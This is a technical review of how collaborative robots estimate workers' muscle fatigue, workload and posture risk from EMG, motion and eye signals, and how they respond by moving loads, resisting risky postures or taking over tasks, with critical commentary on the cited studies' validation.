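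Otálora, Segatto and colleagues (2023) process the signal from the biceps in a typical way in *Data-Driven Approach for Upper Limb Fatigue Estimation Based on Wearable Sensors*. They clean the skin with alcohol and record 1,024 readings per second. A filter keeps only the frequencies between 15 and 450 hertz, which removes slow drift and some of the disturbance from movement. The software then *rectifies* the signal by making every negative reading positive, because the positive and negative swings would otherwise average out to zero. Finally, it averages the readings over a moving window of 200 milliseconds to produce a smooth curve.

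The remaining step is to scale this curve to the person. Participants contract the muscle as hard as they can for five seconds, three times, with rests in between. The average is their *maximum voluntary contraction* (MVC), and the muscle's activity is

$$A = \frac{\text{EMG}}{\text{EMG at MVC}}$$

If the smoothed signal is 0.09 millivolts now and was 0.45 millivolts at the maximum, the activity is 20%. This number depends on how hard the person tried during calibration. Someone who produced only 80% of their true maximum will get readings that are 25% too high for the rest of the session.

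### Why the classic signs need steady effort

A muscle that holds a constant load shows two well-known signs of fatigue. The amplitude of its EMG rises, because the body brings in additional fibres to keep up the force. The signal also shifts towards lower frequencies, because pulses travel more slowly along tired fibres. Researchers usually track this shift with the mean frequency,

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sum_j f_j P_j}{\sum_j P_j}$$

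where $P_j$ is the power of the signal at frequency $f_j$, or with the median frequency, which has half of the power below it and half above. If a signal has half of its power at 60 hertz and half at 120 hertz, its mean frequency is 90 hertz. If fatigue moves power downwards until two thirds of it is at 60 hertz, the mean falls to 80 hertz.

Both signs are harder to interpret when the effort keeps changing. The amplitude rises when a muscle tires, but also when the load gets heavier. In sawing, it rises and falls with every stroke, so two readings may differ only because they come from different parts of the stroke. The muscle also slides under the electrodes as the arm moves. Lorenzini, Kim and colleagues (2019) warn in *A New Overloading Fatigue Model for Ergonomic Risk Assessment* that this can lead to wrong conclusions. Fatigue also sets in later when a muscle is moving, because the muscle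 relaxes briefly in every cycle, which improves blood flow.

Some signs of fatigue remain in the EMG signal. Kiki and colleagues compared each cycle of the same movement with the first one and found that, on average, the mean and median frequencies fell while the amplitude rose. But the strength of these trends varied a lot between people, and some relied more on one part of the shoulder muscle than others did. *Influence of Muscle Fatigue on Electromyogram-Kinematic Correlation During Robot-Assisted Upper Limb Training* reports a similar rise in power and fall in median frequency in the most active muscles, and a weaker correlation between EMG and movement as the muscles tired. The same amount of electrical activity can therefore correspond to a different amount of useful work at the end of a session than at the start.

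### Adding up effort

Another approach is to ignore the frequencies and keep a running total of effort. Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2017) do this in *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation*, with a model based on the charging of a capacitor. A muscle's fatigue index $V$ runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \begin{cases} (1-V)\,\dfrac{A}{C} & \text{if } A \ge A_{\text{th}} \\[2ex] -V\,\dfrac{R}{C} & \text{if } A < A_{\text{th}} \end{cases}$$

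$A$ is the muscle's activity as a fraction of its maximum. $C$ is the muscle's capacity, so a muscle with a large $C$ tires slowly. $A_{\text{th}}$ is the activity below which the muscle counts as resting, and $R$ sets how fast it recovers. The index rises towards 1 under constant effort and falls towards 0 during rest, in both cases quickly at first and then more slowly.

To find $C$, the researchers ask the person to hold a fixed level of activity until it becomes too uncomfortable. They assume that the index has then reached 0.993, which gives

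$$C = -\frac{A_{\text{ref}}\,T_{\text{end}}}{\ln(1-0.993)} \approx \frac{A_{\text{ref}}\,T_{\text{end}}}{4.96}$$

where $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the activity level and $T_{\text{end}}$ is how long the person lasted. They do this at 20% and at 50% of the maximum and average the two results.

Suppose a person can hold 20% for 10 minutes and 50% for 2 minutes and 40 seconds. These times give capacities of 24 and 16 seconds, which average about 20. The person then saws for two minutes at 20%, rests for a minute and saws for another minute at 40%. With $R$ at 0.5, the value Peternel and colleagues use, the index changes as follows.

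| Minute | Muscle activity | Fatigue index at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.70 |
| 3 | Rest | 0.16 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.75 |

An earlier version of the model, from 2016, did not account for recovery. It would have kept the index at 0.70 during the rest and then raised it to 0.91 by the end, so a robot would have treated a worker the same way whether or not they took a break.

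The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which assumes that halving the effort doubles the time a person can last. That isn't true of this person, so the two calibration times gave different capacities. With the average capacity of 20, the index reaches 0.993 after about 8 minutes at 20% effort, although the person can last for 10. At 50% effort, the index takes 3 minutes and 18 seconds to reach 0.993, but the person gives up after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The warning therefore comes too late for the heavier work, where a delay is more likely to do harm.

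The index measures how close a person is to giving up, so an index of 0.70 doesn't mean they have lost 70% of their strength. It is 0.993 when someone gives up, whether they were holding 20% of their maximum and may have only 20% of their strength left, or holding 50% and may still have half. The index also rises more slowly as it gets higher. In the example it reaches 0.70 after two minutes, less than a quarter of the time it takes to reach 0.993.

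The recovery term is the least certain part. One minute of rest removes 78% of the index in the example. Peternel and colleagues describe their value of $R$ as conservative and say it should be tuned to the person and the muscle, but used 0.5 for everyone in these experiments.

### Sawing and polishing with a robot

Peternel and colleagues tested the model in tasks shared by a person and a robot. In the first, the person and a KUKA robot arm held opposite ends of a saw. Electrodes on the front and back of the person's shoulder supplied the fatigue index and helped the robot with its timing. When the person pulled, their muscle activity rose and the robot made its arm less stiff so that the saw could move. When the saw reached the person's end, the robot stiffened its arm and pulled the saw back.

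During this phase the robot was also learning the stroke. Its software fitted a repeating movement, built from 25 overlapping curves, to the arm's motion. It tracked the rhythm separately, so the person could still change the speed. When either shoulder muscle passed a set level of fatigue, the robot stopped learning and produced the strokes by itself. The person could then partly relax, but still had to steady their end of the saw. They could also pause or restart the work. In the second task, polishing a surface, the robot likewise took over the tiring part, while the person kept deciding which spot to polish.

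These experiments show that a robot can learn a heavy task from its partner and take it over when an EMG-based index passes a threshold. The takeover would work just as well if the index were inaccurate and triggered it at a bad moment. *Adaptive Robot Mediated Upper Limb Training Using Electromyogram Based Muscle Fatigue Indicators* reports that people managed more repetitions of a strength exercise when a robot adapted it to signs of fatigue in their EMG than with manual adaptation or none. Part of this benefit may simply come from making the exercise easier.

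The switch between tiring and recovering can make a muscle appear to recover while it is still working. Suppose the resting threshold is 5% and the index in the earlier example is at 0.5. Activity just above the threshold raises the index by about 0.1 percentage points per second, while activity just below it lowers the index ten times as fast. If the muscle's activity hovers around 5%, small fluctuations in the signal can therefore lower the index overall.

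Andres, Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Arbitration of Authority in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, use separate thresholds for entering and leaving the tiring state so that the model does not switch rapidly between states. They demonstrated their system in a polishing task, with an electrode on the latissimus dorsi, a large back muscle that helps push the arm down. They made the model more sensitive than usual there to get a faster response, so its fatigue values are a poor measure of how tired the person really was.

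### Estimating single muscles without electrodes

Electrodes are inconvenient in a factory and cannot measure muscles deep in the arm. A force sensor on the robot avoids these problems but measures only the combined force of many muscles. Several muscles act on the elbow, for example, and countless combinations of their forces can produce the same push.

In *A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation*, Peternel, Fang and colleagues (2019) use a detailed computer model of the arm's bones and muscles to choose among these combinations, picking the one with the smallest sum of squared muscle activities. This calculation is too slow to run during the task, so the researchers do it beforehand for a range of arm positions and forces, then train a faster statistical model to estimate the forces in between. During the task, the robot needs only the force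 at the hand and the position of the arm.

Each muscle then has its own fatigue index, with the estimated muscle force $f_m$ in place of the EMG activity. The time until a muscle reaches a chosen level of fatigue $V_{\text{th}}$ is

$$T = -\frac{C}{f_m}\,\ln(1 - V_{\text{th}})$$

and the arm lasts only as long as its first muscle to reach that level. For a person pressing a polishing tool upwards with 40 newtons, the model gave a best position in which the arm would last 28.6 seconds. For the same force downwards, the best position gave 907 seconds, because the weight of the arm helps. These are predictions of the model, and the experiment did not test how long people could really keep going.

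Six men then drilled into an object that the robot held. When any muscle's index reached 70%, the robot turned the object so that the opposing muscles did the work. EMG recordings, which the robot did not use, confirmed that activity moved from one group of muscles to the other in all six men. The participants agreed that their arms were less tired than in a run without this change, and preferred the robot's help. However, the researchers based the length of the comparison run on that of the assisted run, so the comparison had to come second, when the men may already have been more tired. In the questionnaire, they also asked directly whether the men had felt less tired when the robot managed their fatigue, which invites agreement.

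The method cannot measure wasted effort. Someone who braces their arm by tensing the biceps and triceps against each other may be working hard while their hand exerts little force. The calculation assumes that people use their muscles efficiently, so it would estimate little activity in either muscle. EMG records this tension directly, as long as the electrodes are on the right muscles.

### Overloaded joints

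Lorenzini and colleagues estimate fatigue for each joint, without modeling the muscles. Their model is for light tools, such as a 1.5-kilogram spray gun, that hardly strain anyone at first but become tiring with prolonged use. It has the same form as the capacitor model, but the input is the extra torque the tool puts on the joint, as a fraction of the most the joint can bear. If the tool's weight is known, the robot needs only a way to track the person's posture. In the experiments, people wore a suit with 17 motion sensors.

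The extra torque leaves out the weight of the body. A painter who holds an empty hand at shoulder height would accumulate no fatigue in this model, although their shoulder would soon tire. The model treats the joint as recovering whenever the extra torque is below a third of its maximum. As printed, the recovery equation would make fatigue rise during rest. The equation probably describes recovered strength rather than fatigue, since the estimated fatigue did fall in the experiments.

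To check the model, ten people held the weight of the spray gun with a raised arm for 30, 60 and 90 seconds. The researchers compared the estimated fatigue with the drop in the EMG's mean frequency, which is a fairly reliable sign of fatigue when the arm is still.

| Time | Fall in frequency, front of shoulder | Estimated rise in shoulder fatigue | Fall in frequency, biceps | Estimated rise in elbow fatigue |
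|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 7% | 65% | None | 32% |
| 60 seconds | 16% | 87% | 4% | 46% |
| 90 seconds | 25% | 94% | 8% | 57% |

Both measures increase with time, which Lorenzini and colleagues count as support for the model, but any quantity that grows with time would meet that test. The two also follow different curves. Between 60 and 90 seconds, the frequency in the shoulder fell about as much as in the previous half minute, while the estimated fatigue had almost levelled off. People also differed widely. After 30 seconds, the standard deviation of the fall in shoulder frequency was 10 percentage points, more than the average fall.

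The researchers then connected the model to a robot that held a car bumper for one woman to paint. When the estimated fatigue in a joint reached half its maximum, the robot moved the bumper to a height that put less load on that joint. The trial shows that a robot can respond to the model's fatigue estimates during a task, but it had too few participants to establish how much this helps.

### Learning fatigue from examples

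All these equations assume that fatigue grows in a particular way. Kiki and colleagues instead trained computer models to find the pattern in each person's EMG. University students repeated the side-to-side movement in 10-second cycles while the robot resisted like a thick liquid. They lasted about 23 or 24 cycles on average, or roughly four minutes. Each student did this six times, with five-minute rests.

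The models estimated the *fraction of cycles to fatigue*, which is 50% when a person has done half of the cycles they will manage in that trial. The researchers trained separate models for each person on five trials and tested them on the sixth, repeating this until every trial had been the test. The typical error (root mean square) was 20.8 percentage points for a neural network that analysed the changing frequencies of the EMG, 23.3 and 24.8 points for two methods based on decision trees, and 26.9 points for simple linear regression.

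A program that always output 50% would have an error of about 29 points, so linear regression was barely better than that. Another program could count the cycles and divide by the average number that people managed. The spread of about seven cycles around that average suggests an error of roughly 15 points for this method, if that spread covers all the trials. This simple counter needs no electrodes and might have beaten every model in this experiment.

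A counter works only if the task never changes, so the stronger argument for EMG is that it might carry over to other movements. The researchers tried this with one person by training the models on the side-to-side movement and testing them on vertical and circular ones.

| Error in percentage points | Vertical, 6 training trials | Vertical, 18 training trials | Circular, 6 training trials | Circular, 18 training trials |
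|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 27.1 | 15.8 | 30.1 | 22.4 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 20.3 | 20.6 | 25.6 | 23.4 |

With enough data, the neural network was about as accurate on the new movements as on the old one. Linear regression failed on the vertical movement, with an error above 100 points. The result is promising, but it comes from one person who had to exhaust the same arm 18 times to provide the training data.

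Kiki and colleagues tested their models only on people whose data had also been used for training. Otálora and colleagues came closer to testing on new people. They asked 30 people aged 18 to 30 to do biceps curls to exhaustion and trained models to distinguish low, moderate and high fatigue. They used data from 21 people for training and the remaining 30% for testing. The best model was right 96.2% of the time with all sensors and 95.4% without EMG, when it used only the angle of the elbow and the motion of the wrist and neck. For a single exercise with a fixed weight, movement apparently reveals nearly as much about fatigue as muscle activity does. Fatigue would be harder to estimate in a worker who lifts different objects in different ways.

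### Results from simulated workers

One of the most detailed recent studies was done entirely in simulation. *Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing Using Wearable Sensor Fusion* (Urrea, 2026) simulated 1,536 hours of work by 24 computer-modeled workers with different body sizes. It reports 89.3% accuracy in classifying three levels of fatigue, and it tested the network on simulated workers left out of the training data. Warnings came about 12 minutes before severe fatigue, and reassigning tasks after a warning lowered the peak load on the shoulder by 43%.

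The software generated the sensor signals from a model of fatigue, then tested whether a neural network could recover the model's state from those signals. If the model doesn't match how people tire, the network can still be wrong on the factory floor, even if it is accurate in the simulation. Urrea states this limitation and calls for a study with human operators before anyone uses the system.

The simulation is more useful for comparing designs. The network took 22 milliseconds per estimate on a small computer, fast enough for a robot's controller. Removing the EMG signals lowered balanced accuracy, which weights each fatigue level equally, by 7 percentage points, while removing three facts about the context that need no sensor lowered it by 5. This fits the suspicion that simple information about the work explains much of what fatigue models appear to detect from bodily signals.

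Urrea's review of earlier work suggests that, with real people, accuracy typically falls by 8 to 15 percentage points when a model assesses people it was not trained on, and by another 5 to 10 points outside the laboratory. Hwang and colleagues' model reached 87.94% accuracy on unseen people in a group of 35, but it only had to distinguish walking before a tiring step exercise from walking after it. Mohapatra and colleagues predicted how hard 43 workers in real production felt they were working. They trained their model to treat underestimates as worse than overestimates, because missing exhaustion does more harm than giving an unnecessary warning.

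### Mental workload and drowsiness

A task can also be demanding without tiring any muscle. *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Yang and Deng, 2026) estimates the overall workload of a person guiding a robot that is touching a surface. The estimate combines four measures: how much the sideways force fluctuates, how much of the force is not pressing straight onto the surface, how jerky the motion is, and how far the skin's conductance has risen above its resting level. The first three come from the robot's own sensors and have 83% of the weight on average, and more when the path curves sharply.

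In the experiment, 24 people guided a marker along a winding path on a tilted, corrugated board. Each person did this 36 times, for four minutes each time, at different levels of heat, noise and light and with two kinds of robot control. The researchers compared the estimates with the person's pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. For each person, they set the weights using only data from the other 23.

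The average rank correlation between the estimate and pupil size was 0.308, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was positive for 23 of the 24 people but negative or absent in about a quarter of the trials. A neural network did about equally well, at 0.313. Within the beginning, middle and end of the trials, the correlations were only 0.002, 0.112 and 0.068. The estimate seems to capture a slow trend over several minutes but not whether a particular bend in the path was difficult. Chen and colleagues designed the method for live use but have evaluated it only on recorded data.

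Xiong and colleagues' workload score comes from a camera, so it needs no contact with the body. Participants in the gearbox experiment worked at three levels of difficulty and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. The ratings rose with difficulty, especially for mental demand and time pressure. But participants gave these ratings at the end of a task, so they cannot be used to check whether the camera's score was right at any given moment.

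Goonetilleke and Khalid (2026), in *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration*, use mainly the eyes. Their fatigue score is

$$F = 0.30\,S_{\text{rate}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{duration}} + 0.30\,S_{\text{closure}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{jerk}}$$

where the four parts, each between 0 and 1, represent how often the person blinks, how long the blinks last, how much of the past minute their eyes were mostly closed, and how unsteadily their hand moves. The blink rate counts as rested at 12 blinks per minute and as fully fatigued at 28. The robot slows down in steps as the score rises, and stops at 0.80.

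No one has shown that this score measures fatigue in the robot's operator. The study had one participant, and a fault in the eye-tracking glasses forced the researchers to simulate the eye signals. They confirmed only that the robot reacts correctly to a given score. Because the score uses fixed limits, a rested person who naturally blinks 28 times a minute would score 0.30 from blinking alone, which is enough for the robot to classify them as mildly fatigued and slow down. Even a well-calibrated score would mostly reflect drowsiness, so an alert worker with an exhausted shoulder could still get a low score.

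### What counts as the truth

These studies compare their estimates with very different measures, and few use loss of strength, which defines fatigue. Measuring it directly would mean repeatedly asking the person to push as hard as they can, which interrupts the work and tires them further, so most researchers use more convenient measures.

| Study | Standard for the estimate | Test on people not used in training |
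|---|---|---|
| Peternel and colleagues, sawing and polishing | Time until holding an effort became uncomfortable | No, calibrated for each person |
| Lorenzini and colleagues | Fall in EMG frequency | No, calibrated for each person |
| Kiki and colleagues | Share of cycles completed before stopping | No |
| Otálora and colleagues | Ratings of exertion | Yes, by the description of the split |
| Chen and colleagues | Pupil size | Yes |
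| Urrea | Internal state of the simulation | Only simulated people |

Ratings of exertion usually come from the Borg scale, on which people report how hard the work feels from 0 to 10. Otálora and colleagues asked for a rating every 20 seconds and filled in the values between. Kiki and colleagues asked after every cycle and found that the ratings closely matched the share of cycles completed, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because every trial began at a rating of 0 and ended when the person reached 10. The match shows that people felt steadily more tired, but not how much strength they had lost, and motivation or discomfort could have affected both measures equally.

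Percentages from different methods also mean different things. When Kiki and colleagues' measure is 70%, a person has completed 70% of the cycles they can manage. When Peternel and colleagues' index is 70%, a person working at constant effort has used about 24% of the time it takes to reach the model's exhaustion level. A designer who copied a threshold from one system to the other would make the robot step in far too early or far too late.

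### Calibrating for each person

People tire at such different rates that a single fatigue threshold would suit few of them. According to Urrea's review, differences in body size and strength alone make the onset of fatigue vary by more than 30% around the average. Age and the mix of fibres in a muscle also matter. Women tend to have a larger share of slow fibres, which favours endurance at low and moderate effort. Most participants in these experiments were young and healthy, so the methods are largely untested on older workers and people with injuries.

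Calibration reduces this problem but takes time. Peternel and colleagues advise repeating the maximum-contraction test whenever someone reattaches the electrodes. If the person in the earlier example reached only 80% of their true maximum in the new test, their readings would be 25% too high, and the index would reach 0.70 after 96 seconds instead of 120. The endurance test should stay valid longer, unless training or another large change alters the person's stamina.

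Lorenzini and colleagues keep the calibration short by timing how long a person can hold one weight at shoulder height and deriving the values for the other joints from typical differences in strength. This spares people a separate test for every joint but assumes that someone whose shoulder tires slowly also has knees that tire slowly. Kiki and colleagues' method is much more demanding. Their participants practised on two separate days and then worked to exhaustion six times, and the researchers fitted each resulting model to only one person.

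## What should the robot do about strain and poor posture?

Posture is easier to measure than fatigue because cameras can capture it and ergonomists already have checklists for rating it. A robot can therefore respond to a raised arm or a bent back before the person gets tired. It can move the work to a better position, resist the risky movement, carry more of the weight or take over the task. This can reduce strain, but people often have reasons for standing the way they do that a posture score doesn't include.

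### From joint angles to a posture score

Software first locates points on the body, such as the shoulder $S$, elbow $E$ and wrist $W$, and then calculates the angles between the lines that join them. The angle at the elbow, for example, is

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\vec{ES}\cdot\vec{EW}}{\lVert\vec{ES}\rVert\,\lVert\vec{EW}\rVert}$$

which is 180 degrees for a straight arm. Kastritsi, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2026), in *Postural Virtual Fixtures for Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies*, first tracked these points with a single camera, about 20 times a second. For their main experiments they switched to a suit of motion sensors, because a camera loses joints that are hidden or out of view. *Occlusion-Robust Multi-Sensory Posture Estimation in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tackles the same problem by combining several kinds of sensor.

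Two checklists turn the angles into a score. RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment) scores mainly the upper body, from 1 to 7, and REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment) scores the whole body, from 1 to 15. A higher score means a greater risk of injury to muscles and joints. *DULA and DEBA* (Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues, 2022) points out that ergonomists usually score only the worst posture they find on site or in a recording, so they can miss other risky moments. A robot can instead compute a score continuously.

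Suppose someone reaches for a part on a bench. They lean forward 15 degrees, with the elbow at 100 degrees, the neck and wrist straight, and nothing heavy in the hand. RULA gives the upper arm 1 point if it is raised up to 20 degrees, 2 points up to 45, 3 points up to 90 and 4 points beyond that. The lean gives the trunk 2 points. RULA's tables combine the points for all body parts into a total. The middle column below shows this total for different upper-arm angles. The last column shows a smooth score that Kastritsi and colleagues derived from RULA's limits, on which 1 is a good posture and 0 a high-risk one.

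| Upper arm raised by | RULA total (higher is worse) | Smooth score (lower is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| 35° | 2 | 0.34 |
| 40° | 2 | 0.26 |
| 44° | 2 | 0.17 |
| 46° | 3 | 0.17 |
| 75° | 3 | 0.17 |
| 85° | 3 | 0.09 |
| 95° | 3 | 0 |

A RULA total of 2 counts as acceptable, while 3 calls for further investigation. If a robot pushes back with 12 newtons whenever the total reaches 3, and the camera's reading wavers by a degree or two around 45 degrees, the force will switch on and off several times a second and jerk the handle. The smooth score hardly changes over that range, so a force based on it hardly changes either.

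The flat stretches cause a different problem for planning software, which often looks for a better posture by checking whether a small change lowers the score. When the upper arm is between 46 and 95 degrees, a small change in its angle doesn't affect the RULA total. Kastritsi and colleagues' score is also flat from 45 to 80 degrees, so it is better suited to a robot that resists movement than to one that searches for the best posture.

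To get a score with a usable slope, Yazdani and colleagues trained neural networks on 6 million computer-generated postures for each checklist. Rounded to whole numbers, the networks' outputs matched the original scores at least 98% of the time. A simpler method is to join the steps with sloping lines. *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for REBA, although its shoulder formula, as printed, still jumps from about 1.1 to 2 at 45 degrees. The paper also places the first shoulder limit at 40 degrees instead of 20.

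Smoothing can also change which postures count as risky. Kastritsi and colleagues multiply the scores for each joint, so one joint that scores zero makes the whole score zero. If the person in the example raises their arm to 46 degrees and straightens the elbow to 130, the RULA total stays at 3 out of 7, but the smooth score falls to 0. The robot would resist a reach that an ergonomist using the paper checklist would only look into.

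### Moving the work to a better place

When a person and a robot carry something together, the robot can change the person's posture by moving the object. In their co-carrying study, Li and colleagues calculate a new set of joint angles $q$ for the person's arms by minimising

$$\alpha\, s(q)^2 + \beta\, m(q)^2 + \gamma \sum_i \left(q_i - q_i^{\text{init}}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the posture score of the worse arm, and $m$ measures how far the arms' ability to produce force in the direction of the load is from a reference level. The last term penalises large departures from the person's starting posture. Both hands are holding the object, so the distance between them must stay the same. The robot then moves the object to bring the person's hands to the positions the new posture requires.

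Three people tried this with a two-armed robot and objects weighing 3 to 4.5 kilograms. The researchers recorded EMG from eight arm muscles before and after the robot moved the object.

| Participant | Trials | Fall in average muscle activity | Fall in the highest activity of any muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17.0% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 15 | 36.6% | 37.6% |
| 3 | 9 | 39.2% | 42.2% |

The reductions are large for two of the three people, but an average can hide load that shifts from one muscle to another. In one of the second participant's trials, average activity fell by 36% while activity in one left-arm muscle rose by 50%. The researchers also assumed that the legs and trunk stayed still, so they would have missed any strain that moved there.

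Each person first gripped the object the way they preferred. One held a box from below with both hands, and another held it by opposite corners. The robot then moved them out of that posture. The researchers measured muscle activity but did not ask anyone whether the new position felt better, whether they could still see where they were going, or why they had chosen the first grip.

A robot can also look after posture along the way, not just at the end. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe an *ergonomic field*, which gives every combination of joint angles a distance from a comfortable region $\Omega$:

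$$f(q) = \min_{q' \in \Omega} \lVert w\,(q - q') \rVert$$

The weights $w$ make some joints count more than others. If the shoulder has a weight of 2 and its comfortable range ends at 20 degrees, a person whose shoulder is at 50 degrees is at a distance of 60 from that joint alone. The slope of the field always gives the change of posture that would shorten the distance fastest, and the robot combines this direction with the direction of its goal. Compared with moving directly from point to point, this method lowered average posture scores by up to 10.31% in drilling and 5.60% in carrying.

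These gains are modest, and a robot that holds only the object has limited control over the person's body. The person can put their hand in the same position with a low or raised elbow, so they may reach the planned point in a worse posture than planned.

### Resisting a risky movement

Kastritsi and colleagues let the person lead, but make the robot harder to move when their posture becomes risky. Their robot is an arm on a wheeled base that carries a tool or a box while the person steers it by a handle. The software keeps track of an invisible marker that follows the handle as long as the person's posture is good. When the posture score reaches zero, the marker stays behind, and a virtual spring pulls the handle back towards it with

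$$F = 600 \times d$$

where $F$ is in newtons and $d$ is the distance to the marker in metres. Moving 2 centimetres further into the risky posture therefore meets 12 newtons of resistance. The marker starts to follow again when the person moves back or corrects their posture, for example by stepping closer instead of stretching.

Fourteen people, aged about 29 on average, used the robot to guide a glue gun along paths on a table, five times with the resistance and five times without. With the resistance, their average posture score was better, and they entered high-risk postures less often and spent less time in them. They also rated the work as less physically demanding (p < 0.05). Some of the improvement in posture was expected, because the researchers measured posture with the same score that triggered the resistance, but the ratings of physical demand didn't depend on that score.

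Some of the improvement remained after the resistance was removed. People who had worked with the resistance first kept a better posture in their later run without it than people who started without it. This suggests that they had learned something, but the comparison is between two small groups in a single session, and the habit may not last a week.

Participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably between the two conditions (p = 0.44), nor did their confidence in using the system (p = 1.00). With 14 people, a moderate loss of control could have gone undetected. None of them had a production target to meet or an injury to protect, and people in those situations would be most likely to object to a robot that pushes back.

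In a second task, people carried a box across a room, and the robot would not switch from arm movements to driving until their posture score reached 0.5. Their average score while driving was 136% higher than without this rule, but the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.08). This rule is stricter than resistance because people can't push through it, even if they have a good reason.

A gentler option is for the robot to suggest a better posture. In Yazdani and colleagues' framework, software searches for the most comfortable posture that keeps the person's hand in nearly the same place, and the person can accept or refuse it. Someone operating a robot remotely has even more freedom, because they can briefly disconnect the controls, move to a better position while the robot stays still, and then continue.

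### Carrying more of the load

A robot can also reduce strain by bearing the weight itself. In *Interdisciplinary evaluation of a robot physically collaborating with workers*, Cherubini, Navarro and colleagues (2023) studied a job at a Dutch gear factory. Workers there lift gears of up to 20 kilograms out of a bin, fix them in a machine, clean off rough edges and place them in another bin. The researchers recreated the job in their laboratory with a 5.3-kilogram gear. A two-armed mobile robot lifted the gear out of the first bin, held it in the air while the person brushed it, and placed it in the second bin.

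During the brushing, the robot supported the gear's weight so the person could raise or tilt it as they chose. It resisted only in proportion to speed, at 150 newtons for each metre per second, so moving the gear at 10 centimetres per second took about 15 newtons.

Eleven people did the job three times with the robot and three times without. With the robot, five of the six arm muscles the researchers recorded spent significantly more of the brushing time below 5% of their maximum activity. The sixth, at the front of the shoulder, showed no significant difference. Brushing took about 12 or 13 seconds either way, but the whole job took 91.9 seconds with the robot and 51.9 without it. The company can accept the delay because it makes only one gear about every nine minutes. On a faster production line, the same reduction in effort would lower output.

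Seven workers from the factory also filled in the questionnaire, but they had only watched a simulation of the robot. They rated their intention to use such a robot at 4.4 out of 5 on average, about the same as the people who had worked with it. They were open to the idea, but they might not still want the robot after a week of working with it and having to wait for it.

People seem to mind less when a robot takes over force than when it takes over movement. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) compared ways of dividing a shared task in which one partner supplies the force and the other controls the position. Participants preferred to control the position and leave the force to the robot, and they found this arrangement less frustrating and less physically demanding. They rated themselves as less useful when the robot controlled the position. A robot that takes the weight but also decides where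 the load goes could therefore lose some of the goodwill it gains by reducing effort.

### Giving tasks to the robot

If a job consists of separate tasks, the robot can take over the ones that strain the person most. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, review several ways of choosing these tasks. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as giving the robot any task with a REBA score above a safe limit. Other systems search for the division of work with the lowest combined score for time and strain.

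One system in the review tracks each worker's accumulated wear, based on their RULA scores and how long they hold each posture. Suppose a lift carries a penalty of 30 for the robot and 20 plus accumulated wear for the worker, and each lift adds 4 to the worker's wear. The penalties for the worker's first three lifts are 20, 24 and 28. The fourth would be 32, above the robot's 30, so the software assigns it to the robot. The worker gets the task back after recovering. An employer could also use this record for purposes other than dividing the work.

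If a task can't be split up, the robot can change its share of the effort, as in the sawing experiment. But strain is only one of the things that affect which tasks people prefer. A worker may enjoy the heavy part of a job and dislike the fiddly part. Lagomarsino and colleagues warn that a robot with too much authority can leave people disengaged from the work.

Another system in the review partly allows for this. It shows workers the proposed division of tasks in augmented reality and lets them reject tasks they don't want. Each time a worker rejects a task, the software raises the penalty for assigning it to that worker, so it becomes less likely to offer it again. An explicit refusal is better evidence of what a person wants than their posture is, but the system doesn't record the reason for it. Someone who rejects a lifting task today because of a sore back may want it again next week.

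### Touching the body in care

In care work, the robot itself can cause strain. A robot washing someone in bed may have to reach across their body, so that its forearm presses on their stomach while its hand wipes their shoulder. People differ in how much contact they accept and where. Reducing pressure in one place can also increase it in another, so the robot has to decide which contact matters most.

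Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, began with a survey of 98 people aged 32 to 77, many of whom had limited mobility or a disability. Participants considered 37 regions of the body and several reasons for touching them. For practical help, they were most willing to let a robot touch their arms, hands and back. The researchers used the answers to set an initial limit on the force for each part of the body:

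$$f_{\max} = 0.7 \times f_{\text{pain}} \times S$$

Here $f_{\text{pain}}$ is a published pain limit, and $S$ is how often people chose that part, divided by how often they chose the most popular one. If the pain limit is 100 newtons and people chose the part half as often as the most popular one, the robot starts with a limit of 35 newtons. The formula assumes that people who are less willing to be touched somewhere also want less force there, which is a cautious starting point. But someone may dislike any touch on the stomach and still prefer a firm hand on the back to a light one.

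The person can then correct the limits by speaking. If they say that their stomach hurts a bit, the software slightly lowers the limit for the stomach. The robot moves away from the body and tests different priorities in a simulation of the person and the arm, so the person doesn't have to feel every failed attempt. For example, it might put keeping a light touch on the stomach ahead of following the washing path exactly. It then resumes with the priorities that worked best.

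Eight people tried the system in a bed-washing task, and seven preferred it to a method that always dealt first with the contact furthest above its limit. None of the eight had a visible mobility limitation, so people who depend on such care may respond differently. In a separate test, 10 of 11 people preferred describing their discomfort in words to giving the robot a change in force in newtons.

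Madan and colleagues note that what people say they would accept can differ from what feels comfortable when the robot touches them. Comfort also changes with posture, clothing and fatigue, so they treat the survey as a first guess and let the person's complaints during the task override it.

### When people prefer the worse posture

A worker may lean over a part to see it better, stretch for a tool because walking around the bench takes longer, or bend their back to spare a painful knee. Kastritsi and colleagues' score covers only the upper body, so it would count the bent back as a risk but leave out the relief to the knee. A worker may also hold a posture out of habit. The posture is then weak evidence of a preference, but changing it still takes effort.

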